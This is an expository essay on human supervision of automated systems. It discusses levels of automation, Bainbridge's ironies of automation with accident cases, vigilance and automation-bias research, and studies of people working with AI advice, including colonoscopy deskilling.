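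They also object that the scale mixes parts of the task (finding options, choosing one and starting the action) with ways of working together (asking, approving and reporting). The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion because it can mean either that a machine needs no help or that nobody directs it. Calling a computer at level 6 "semi-autonomous" obscures the fact that it may be able to do the whole task without help and yet begin only when a person asks.

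How autonomous a machine seems also depends on the size of the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organized by the American defence research agency DARPA. A car that completed the course was fully autonomous for the purposes of the race, but it could not fetch groceries. A car that could follow a road but not handle traffic was also fully autonomous if the task was to follow an empty road. Sheridan and Verplank had avoided this problem by limiting their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers dropped the limit and applied the levels to whole systems.

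The most serious of these objections concerns interdependence, or how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work. At level 6 the computer leaves time for a veto, which is useful only if somebody is following events closely enough to know when to use it. The person and the computer are then working at the same time, although the scale presents their work as a sequence of handovers. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers start with this interdependence instead of the level. In the train example, a designer would ask what the controller must know about the hidden trains to judge the three plans.

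Reproductions of the table often label its ends "low" and "high", which makes it easy to read as advice to aim for the high end. More automation need not leave the person with less control, although putting the levels on a single scale suggests that it must. In railway signalling, for example, the machinery that stops a controller from sending two trains into the same section of track acts without her approval, but it lets her try a bolder plan for a late express without risking a collision.

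Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They agree that the models' predictions often fail to match what observers see in these systems. They want researchers to study fewer constrained, artificial situations and more of the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

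In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but he says the original report was never meant to provide any. Elsewhere he remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

This is a good defence of the 1978 scale, but it does not cover the revision of 2000. In that revision, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and how far, so their model should be judged on the guidance it gives. They acknowledge interdependence more than their critics sometimes suggest, writing that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, instead of simply reducing their work. But the levels do not describe those demands, so a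 designer who writes down only the four levels will leave them out.

A defender of the levels can still say that somebody has to decide whether the software or the controller sets the signals, and that naming the choices helps. Inagaki reports that engineers still use the levels in aviation, railways, cars and nuclear plants. The scale works well enough as a shared vocabulary, but it becomes misleading when a designer treats the level as a full description of the job.

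### Would Simondon have objected to the scale?

Simondon denied that a machine improves as it becomes more automatic, so his view conflicts with treating Sheridan's scale as a ranking from worse to better. Sheridan did not treat it that way himself, and nothing in the scale implies that level 7 is technically better than level 4. After setting out the six-step version, he asked how far people should trust the machine and "how far to let it go". He wanted a mix of human and machine that would satisfy workers' aspirations as well as produce goods.

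Sheridan and Simondon were also describing different properties. Sheridan's levels show how much a person still decides, whereas Simondon's margin of indeterminacy is about how open the machine is to outside information. A machine can therefore be high on Sheridan's scale and still open. A program that reroutes trains without consulting anyone, but takes account of snow, broken signals and messages from the neighbouring network, is at level 10 and has a wide margin. A program that suggests holding the freight train whatever the circumstances is only at level 4, because the controller can ignore it, but it is closed in Simondon's sense and near what he called automatism.

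At level 10 the computer ignores the person, so it loses one source of information. Simondon would consider this a serious defect in a technical ensemble, because a coordinator could not adjust the program while it ran, even if it could respond to every sensor and machine on the network. This would give him a reason to reject level 10 that doesn't depend on how much the machine does.

A disagreement remains about what needs describing. The scale covers one person, one computer and one decision, while Simondon's coordinator deals with relations among several machines. Two neighbouring railways, for example, might both run conflict software at level 6, with each program holding its own trains at the border until the other railway's trains have cleared. Nothing would move, even though both programs are at the same level and each could be working correctly by its own rules. Someone would have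 to notice that the two rules are incompatible and change one. Sheridan's supervisor may well do this, since Sheridan allows one person to oversee several processes at once, but the scale has no level for it.

Human-factors researchers also shared some of Simondon's worries about the person in the system. The foreword to Fitts's report includes a warning from a reviewer, Thomas Gordon, that human engineering must not rely only on a "machine" model of human behaviour. Simondon objected to cybernetics on similar grounds. Sheridan feared that remote-controlled robots would alienate their operators. An operator might lose contact with the product, lose her old skills, come to feel inferior to the machine or enslaved by it, and stop taking responsibility for what it did. She might also fail to understand what it would do next, which is alienation in nearly Simondon's sense.

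Simondon thought this lack of understanding was the main cause of alienation, while Sheridan lists it as one of several. Sheridan recommends educating operators and giving them a say in whether an employer introduces the machines and how it uses them. This is less than Simondon asked for, since he wanted users to own and choose their machines, but an employer could agree to it without giving up ownership of the factory.

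## Why did Bainbridge argue that automation makes the operator's task harder?

A person who can veto a computer's action, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale, has to know when to do so. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation erodes that knowledge. She argued that automating an industrial process may increase its operator's problems instead of removing them. She called such results ironies because they are the opposite of what one would expect. The first is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator.

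In a 2017 review that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, the accident investigator Strauch links her paper to the accident at Three Mile Island. Investigators had blamed operator errors, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without operators. Bainbridge was among those who explained why this could make matters worse. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemicals and power generation, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

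### What the designer leaves to the operator

Designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient try to remove her from the system. Bainbridge finds two ironies in this. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Bainbridge had no firm figures on this, because the people who collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that are hard to interpret. Second, designers still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

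The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. Suppose a chemical reactor has to go from 180 to 190 degrees. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature rises smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the temperature oscillate around the target. Knowing how large a correction to make, and when, is a skill that fades without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a computer control the reactor may therefore have become a novice again.

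Once the temperature starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her last correction. She also usually takes over after something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that an operator in this position needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Strauch thinks an accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* matched this description almost exactly. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system and raised its steering limit to silence some alarms. The second mate took over the watch, saw the ship turning more and more sharply, switched to manual steering and made the swings worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and the accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Poor manual skill may have contributed, but the mate also did not know which settings his superiors had chosen,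 and more steering practice would not have solved that problem.

Bainbridge distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that operators need. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which they use to invent a response to an unusual fault. They acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

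The other kind is knowledge of what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. They used this time to make predictions and decisions that would be useful later, such as that the reactor would soon need more cooling, rather than to memorize readings. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do this, so she acts on very little information.

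### Watching a computer that decides better

Monitoring looks easier than taking over, so an employer might give the job to someone unskilled. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Employers often made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

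Bainbridge considers another problem more serious. The company installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she calls "an impossible task". If the computer's rules are fully specified, it applies them faster than the operator can, and to more variables, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate, the operator has no better standard to judge them by.

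Bainbridge's argument is too strong for some decisions, because a result can be easier to check than to produce. A railway controller can see that a plan puts two trains on the same stretch of track without knowing how the software arrived at it. She would find it much harder to tell whether the software had chosen the best of forty safe plans. The argument applies best to decisions like this, where a poor choice looks much like a good one.

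The job may also be unpleasant. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators took over from the computer at night and ran the process by hand unless a manager stayed to stop them. Skilled operators know that they can take over if necessary. Without that skill, she writes, the job is one of the worst kinds, very boring but very responsible. Workers who lose skill also lose status, and may insist on high pay as the last sign of their status.

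Bainbridge sums up these difficulties as the paradox that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She uses "on-line control" to mean running the process from moment to moment. An operator who does this practises the necessary skills, knows the current state of the plant and has a reason to look at the dials. Automation takes this work away, but the operator still needs the abilities that came with it. In an earlier experiment that Strauch describes, Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic version. Later experiments measured the loss of skill and attention more directly.

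### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge suggests several remedies, and usually then explains where each one fails. Alarms are essential when an operator must notice a rare event quickly, and a plant may even need alarms on its alarms. But a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Strauch cites an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Its speed sensors had frozen, and several speed and stall alarms sounded together, which made it harder for the pilots to find the cause. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

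Even a working alarm may not lead to the right diagnosis. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms went off almost at once in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than seventeen hours the controllers believed they were seeing a "column separation", a gap in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls. The remedy for a column separation is more pressure, so they ran the pumps for nearly an hour and a half in total, which forced more oil out of the break. They called their supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor, like an operator, cannot take over if he has not been practising.

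Displays can help by showing the values a process should have, such as the correct temperature for each stage of a batch. Bainbridge objects that operators will not watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails, and that a computer able to generate the correct values could also do the checking. Operators who depend on computer displays may also be lost without them in an emergency, so she favours wiring the most important readings directly to the panel. She also wonders whether a very clear display might teach its users less, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

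She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until neither the controller nor the operator can handle it. Strauch describes a case on a Boeing 747 flying to San Francisco. One of the four engines lost power, and the autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control only after the forces of the dive had pulled out the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft.

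Making a system's failures obvious does not help if nothing has failed. In 2013 a Boeing 777 hit the edge of a runway at San Francisco. One of its pilots had manually reduced the thrust, which caused the automatic throttle to switch to a mode in which it no longer controlled the airspeed. The throttle was working as Boeing had designed it, but Boeing had not told its customers about this feature, and the only sign of the change was a small visual cue. A better warning might have helped, but a designer who considers a mode change normal is unlikely to treat it as a failure that needs a warning.

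Bainbridge says that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods the operator can follow and make decisions slowly enough for the operator to keep up. She admits that this may not be the most efficient method technically, so the owner would lose some of the benefit of automating. Checking does not guarantee better results either. In one study she cites, performance was worse with a computer's help because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

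Her remedies for the difficulty of taking over depend on how quickly a fault develops and whether the process can stop:

- **Automatic shutdown** suits a process that can stop simply and cheaply. It does not suit an aircraft in flight.
- **An automatic emergency response** is necessary for faults that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors. If nobody can make the response reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she says that nobody should build the plant.
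- **Well-practised manual responses** can buy time when a fault develops a little more slowly. Operators need frequent training on a realistic simulator, and designers need to know what kinds of failure to expect.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their everyday skills. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and says they must provide a simulator instead. The airline whose 777 crashed at San Francisco discouraged even occasional manual flying. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so instructors must teach general problem-solving strategies. Strauch notes that the pipeline controllers had also trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine.

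Written procedures also cannot cover every case, and Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most expensive operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice.

In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge considers keeping the operator in on-line control and using the computer for support. The computer can advise operators, catch their errors or take over some tasks when they are busy. This comes closest to resolving the paradox, because operators go on using their skills. But someone following advice reacts more slowly than someone who has planned the actions, and gets no practice in thinking independently. Dividing the work is also difficult. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand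 on a simple control task and better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that help is most useful under heavy load. Yet Sinaiko had observed that people left work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it when loads were heavy.

### What remained unresolved

Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 article, which had raised several of the same concerns about aviation. He believes the ironies were still unresolved. He reasons that no developer could promise a system without unexpected faults, so regulators and the public would keep demanding a human operator, who would still face the problems Bainbridge described. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies,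 although they acknowledge that reported cases cannot show how widespread the problems are.

The same limitation applies to Strauch's accidents, which he chose because they fit Bainbridge's predictions. He does not count the occasions on which operators took over successfully. He also reports that accidents had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet was the one in San Francisco in 2013. He partly credits automatic systems that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. This improvement does not contradict Bainbridge's argument, because automation can make flying safer overall while making the pilot's remaining task harder.

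Strauch adds ironies that Bainbridge had not described. Automation can hide poor skills as well as cause them. One captain, who had failed two flight examinations before passing each on a second attempt, usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. His weakness went unnoticed until 1994, when he crashed near Columbus, Ohio, after failing to watch the airspeed, which he still had to control himself. Operators also never learn some of what their systems can do, because designers keep adding functions and training costs money. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that many pilots taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights.

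Other writers have since applied Bainbridge's ironies to AI. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* claims that most of her observations hold for AI-based automation. Reinbold (2025), in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, applies them to an AI agent that books a restaurant table while its user can "step in at any point". He predicts that agents will still need people, but in more challenging roles. Both are arguments by analogy, so they give a reason to expect trouble but don't show how much there will be.

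### Two reasons why advanced machines need people

Bainbridge and Simondon both hold that more advanced systems need people more, but for different reasons. Bainbridge's operator handles the tasks that nobody automated and the conditions that nobody foresaw. If engineers could automate every task and foresee every fault, most of her reason for needing an operator would disappear, though she also mentions that automating some tasks costs too much and that the public will not accept dangerous systems without people in them. Simondon thinks advanced machines need a coordinator because they are open, so he would still want one in a plant where nothing ever broke.

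Bainbridge begins her paper by quoting Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that even highly automated electric power networks need people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". She concentrates on supervision and on taking over when something goes wrong. Expansion and improvement are closer to what Simondon calls invention. For example, a power company that connects a new wind farm needs someone to make it work with the existing network, even if nothing is broken.

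Bainbridge's paradox supports Simondon's preference for working among machines over watching them. Simondon rejected the overseer's role mainly because it misrepresents what machines are, while Bainbridge shows that the person in that role loses skill and attention. Simondon comes near this point in a passage on hand tools that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint. He says a carpenter's plane lets its user feel whether the shaving lifts cleanly or turns rough because her hand is moving against the grain. But he is explaining how a skilled person learns about the wood through the tool, and does not ask what would happen to that skill if she spent ten years watching a machine do the planing.

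Simondon also gives a reason to expect people to monitor poorly. In the note on individuation that Alombert includes, he says that a machine is a better automaton than a person because it is more precise and more stable. He calls a person a "rather dangerous" automaton, always liable to invent something. Watching a steady dial and following a fixed procedure are both jobs for an automaton. Bainbridge makes much the same point when she complains that operators must follow instructions and also provide intelligence.

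Bainbridge and Simondon seem to disagree about whether people learn from use, but they have different kinds of use in mind. Bainbridge says that people learn how a process works only by using it, by which she means trying something and finding out whether it worked. Simondon was thinking of repetitive work when he wrote that daily use dulls a worker's awareness of her machine. On either account, a worker who pulls the same lever all day learns little. They do disagree about schooling, since Bainbridge's argument implies that pupils would forget most of what Simondon wanted schools to teach them about regulation unless they had something to regulate.

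### Would the coordinator escape the ironies?

Simondon's coordinator seems at first to avoid the difficulties Bainbridge identifies, because he describes her as always at work. Simondon (2018), in *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos*, a Spanish translation of the 1958 introduction, says that the structures inside machines need people to sustain them while the machines run. A conductor is in on-line control throughout a performance, so she has no reason to lose her place in the score. Similarly, a rail controller on a busy line makes decisions all day, sees their results and knows where every train is.

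But she keeps up only the skills she uses. The controller knows the traffic but may not have set a signal by hand for years. Simondon says even a small ensemble contains machines that work on very different scientific principles, and few people could stay in practice with all of them. If one machine fails, the coordinator may have to depend on its own operator, who has been watching it run by itself and has all the problems Bainbridge described.

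The coordinator may also have less work to do. If machines respond well to information from one another, they may go for weeks without needing anyone to make them compatible. Invention is occasional, since a way to connect two railways' signalling has to be invented only once. Simondon calls the coordinator "permanent", but he does not say what she does when the machines don't need her. If she mostly waits, her skills fade and her knowledge of the ensemble's current state goes out of date, as they would for any other operator.

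The controller would therefore need to do enough real coordinating to stay in practice, and it would have to happen slowly enough for a person to follow. Bainbridge's remedies suggest that she could, for example, plan the traffic herself for an hour in each shift, even if the software would do it better. A railway might object to the delays, and Simondon offers no way to weigh them against the value of keeping her skilled.

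## How well do people oversee automation when it is tested?

When a railway lets its controller plan traffic by hand for an hour in each shift, she gets practice, but some trains run late. Whether the practice is worth the delays depends on how much worse she would do if she only watched the software. Researchers have measured this kind of loss in performance since the Second World War, starting with the simplest case, a person watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

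### Watching for a rare signal

British aircrews on wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Despite long training and strong motivation, they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, describes how the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth, whose vigilance experiments Bainbridge later cited, to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move in steps and reported occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

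Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. But people also missed many signals before they had time to tire. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where people were shown about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85 per cent of the signals at the start and 75 per cent at the end. In the other two, they detected roughly 70 per cent at the start and little more than half at the end.

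Few control rooms have 30 faults an hour, and people detect signals less accurately when the signals are rarer. A more reliable machine has fewer faults, which makes this part of the overseer's job harder.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or she may see it as well as before but be more reluctant to report it. False alarms help separate the two explanations, since a reluctant watcher raises fewer of them and also reports fewer real signals. In many experiments both fell, which suggests reluctance. The 2025 review adds that a watcher may simply look away or daydream. She then reports nothing for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer display helps a watcher who cannot make out the signal, while a reluctant one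 needs a reason to report doubtful cases.

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Employers can easily arrange breaks, but feedback is harder to provide because an overseer whose machine hardly ever fails gets few chances to learn whether she would have noticed a failure.

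### When the machine usually works

Most operators have other tasks besides monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The percentage of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions.

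After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. The experimenters called this complacency, which sounds like a criticism, but the operators may have been acting sensibly. They had two other tasks to do by hand, and a routine that behaved the same way every time gave them little reason to keep checking it.

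When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This result is more favourable to human monitors than Mackworth's, though each session lasted only half an hour. It suggests that operators miss some failures because of the other work their employers give them. But a company that introduces automation to save labour is unlikely to make monitoring an operator's only task.

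A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it. It can cause errors of omission, as when a controller misses a conflict because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, as when she holds the wrong train because the software recommended it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that experts show both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Teams are also prone to the bias, so adding a second checker may not help much.

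The evidence from cars is less uniform. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) say that mixed findings led them to conduct a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

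### Taking over after a failure

Once someone notices that automation has failed, a person has to take over the work. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or unable to do this. Experimenters usually study it by letting people work with an automated system and then making it fail. In a 1995 experiment, an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people with a navigation task and then broke down. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept part of the task recovered better than those who had handed all of it over.

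The part of the task a person keeps also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people benefited from having a computer carry out the chosen action, but only while the computer worked. When it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which people responded faster to the events they were monitoring when automation was partial than when it was full.

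Experiments like these are small, and their results do not all agree. A 2014 meta-analysis, whose selection criteria Jamieson and Skraaning consider reasonable, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used the rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, which would be +1 if performance always rose with more automation and −1 if it always fell. While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51. When it failed and people had to resume the task by hand, the average was −0.34, but only nine experiments measured this, and only five of those found worse performance with more automation.

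One of the 18 studies simulated a telerobot, the kind of remote-controlled machine that Sheridan studied. With more automation, people did somewhat better in normal operation and reported a lower workload, but they knew less about what was happening and did worse after a failure.

The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared software that only gathers and analyses information with software that also chooses the action. The correlation with recovery by hand was −0.90, though six experiments are very few. For the rail controller, the risky step would be from a display that predicts a conflict between two trains to a program that decides which one to hold. In the pooled results, each increase in automation seems to add some risk, so they do not show that a medium level is safe. A railway has to weigh this added risk against how often the software fails.

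Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, who had no old skill to lose and little time to get used to the automation. The analysts also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so a large effect could count the same as a small one. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about artificial experiments apply here too, since they share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Even so, the students had the difficulties that Bainbridge predicted for experienced operators, and it is hard to see why years of watching automation would make an operator better at taking over from it.

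### Taking advice from an AI system

In experiments with AI, people more often get advice on one case at a time than watch a continuous process. A doctor might look at a scan, read the program's diagnosis and then give her own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments of this sort that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results.

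On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, an employer would on average have done better to use just the better of the two.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the system's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

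| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is good at a task also knows when to trust her own judgment over the program's. A person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good way of knowing which of the program's answers to reject. Bainbridge made a similar point about asking an operator to check a computer that decides better than she does. In this sample, having the program explain its advice or state its confidence made no significant difference.

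The results varied widely across experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers chose may not represent how people use AI at work. The experiments ended in mid-2023, so they don't show how well people do with newer systems. If the pattern holds, though, better AI will make the problem worse, because it will outperform people at more tasks.

### How an overseer can add errors

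A person can correct most of a system's mistakes and still leave it less accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. An overseer who reviews them all corrects 60 per cent of the errors but also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions.

The system makes 100 errors, and she corrects 60 of them, which leaves 40. It also makes 9,900 correct decisions, and she spoils 495 of them. The total is now 535 errors, or 5.35 per cent, more than five times as many as before. With a less accurate system, the same overseer does better:

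| System's own errors | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 495 | 535 (5.35%) |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 450 | 850 (8.5%) |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 (12%) |

At these rates, she reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she would have to override fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 correct decisions to reduce the total. Counting only the errors she caught would make her look useful in every row of the table, so an employer also has to count the correct decisions she overrode.

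The calculation counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally serious. If the 60 errors she corrects would each have sent a train onto an occupied track, and the 495 she adds each delay a train by two minutes, a railway would accept more errors overall.

She could also review fewer decisions. Suppose the system can flag 500 doubtful decisions that include 80 of its 100 errors. At the same rates, she corrects 48 errors and wrongly changes 21 correct decisions, so the total falls to 73 errors. This works only if the system can identify which of its decisions are likely to be wrong, and she never sees the 20 errors it doesn't flag.

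### What happens to skill when the AI is switched off

The experiments with AI advice mostly show how people perform while they have it, but a study of doctors in Poland looked at what happens to their work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that four Polish centres began using such systems routinely in late 2021.

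*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after. Across 1,443 patients, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

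The second group of patients might have been healthier, but differences in age and sex do not seem to explain the fall in detection. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Even in a statistical model that included age and sex, the odds of detection after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service. The raw percentages give a similar ratio of about 0.73.

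The study was observational, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to a program that marked suspicious spots for them and searched less carefully when it was off, rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion refers cautiously to a possible negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour". A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover quickly if she knew about it, while one who has lost the ability would need to practise.

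Other evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a reassuring signal. A doctor could learn to see adenomas from a program that keeps pointing them out, if she looks for herself first and then compares. So whether AI weakens or improves her skill may depend partly on how she uses it.

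### How close do the experiments come to a coordinator?

Nearly everyone in these experiments watched a machine, acted on its advice or took over when it failed. Those are the jobs of the overseer Simondon rejected, and the results give employers good reason not to rely on an overseer alone. They do not confirm his alternative, the human coordinator, because participants seldom configured machines or connected them to one another.

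The closest tests are those in which one person deals with several machines or displays. Some vigilance experiments were simple versions of this. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people still missed signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the conflict between these results perplexing. In both cases, people only reported on the sources and did not act on them.

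Three of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation come closer to the work of Simondon's coordinator. In one, operators scheduled the work of several unmanned aircraft, and more automation did not significantly change how well they did or how much they knew about the situation. In another, air traffic controllers did about equally well with more automation and with less, including after a failure. In the third, people routing unmanned aircraft did worse with more automation, even while it was working. These results might mean that managing several machines keeps people involved enough to avoid the usual losses, but they might equally mean that the experiments were too small to detect them. Finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

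The complacency experiment suggests that Simondon's coordinator may miss failures even if she always has real work to do. Participants missed failures when busy with other tasks, and caught them when they had only one thing to watch. A rail controller working out how to get an express past a broken-down freight train may know exactly where both trains are and still overlook a fault in a signalling system that has worked for years.

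Some of Vaccaro and colleagues' results are slightly more favourable to Simondon. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, whereas in decision tasks they did worse. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. The work of Simondon's inventor is closer to creating than to approving, though writing a text with a program's help is still very different from making two signalling systems compatible.

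The other result comes from the 3 experiments, out of 106, that assigned some parts of a task to the person and others to the AI system in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the whole sample, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's proposal. The analysis also needed separate scores for the person and the AI system, so it left out tasks that either could not do alone. This excludes the work of Simondon's coordinator, which needs both the machines and a person.

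A direct test of Simondon's idea would give participants machines that each work correctly but have incompatible rules, such as the two railway programs that halt traffic at the border. Some participants would set up and connect the machines, while others would only watch, with the power to intervene. The experimenters would measure how soon each group noticed the conflict and whether they could resolve it. They would also need a program to attempt the same job, because comparing two groups of people could show that coordinators do better than overseers but not that the coordinator has to be human.

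## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean, and which is Simondon's coordinator?

An engineer would probably describe the participants who only watch but can intervene as "on the loop". The ones who set up and connect the machines have no equally obvious label. "In the loop" is a candidate, but people have used it for so many different jobs that its meaning needs clarifying first.

The loop was originally a feedback loop. A pilot sees that the nose of the aircraft has dropped, pulls back the stick, sees the nose rise and eases off. If he lets go, the loop is broken. Control engineers spoke of a "man in the loop", who was another factor to allow for in their calculations. NASA listed the phrase as a topic in a series of monographs on control design, between optimization methods and component dynamics.

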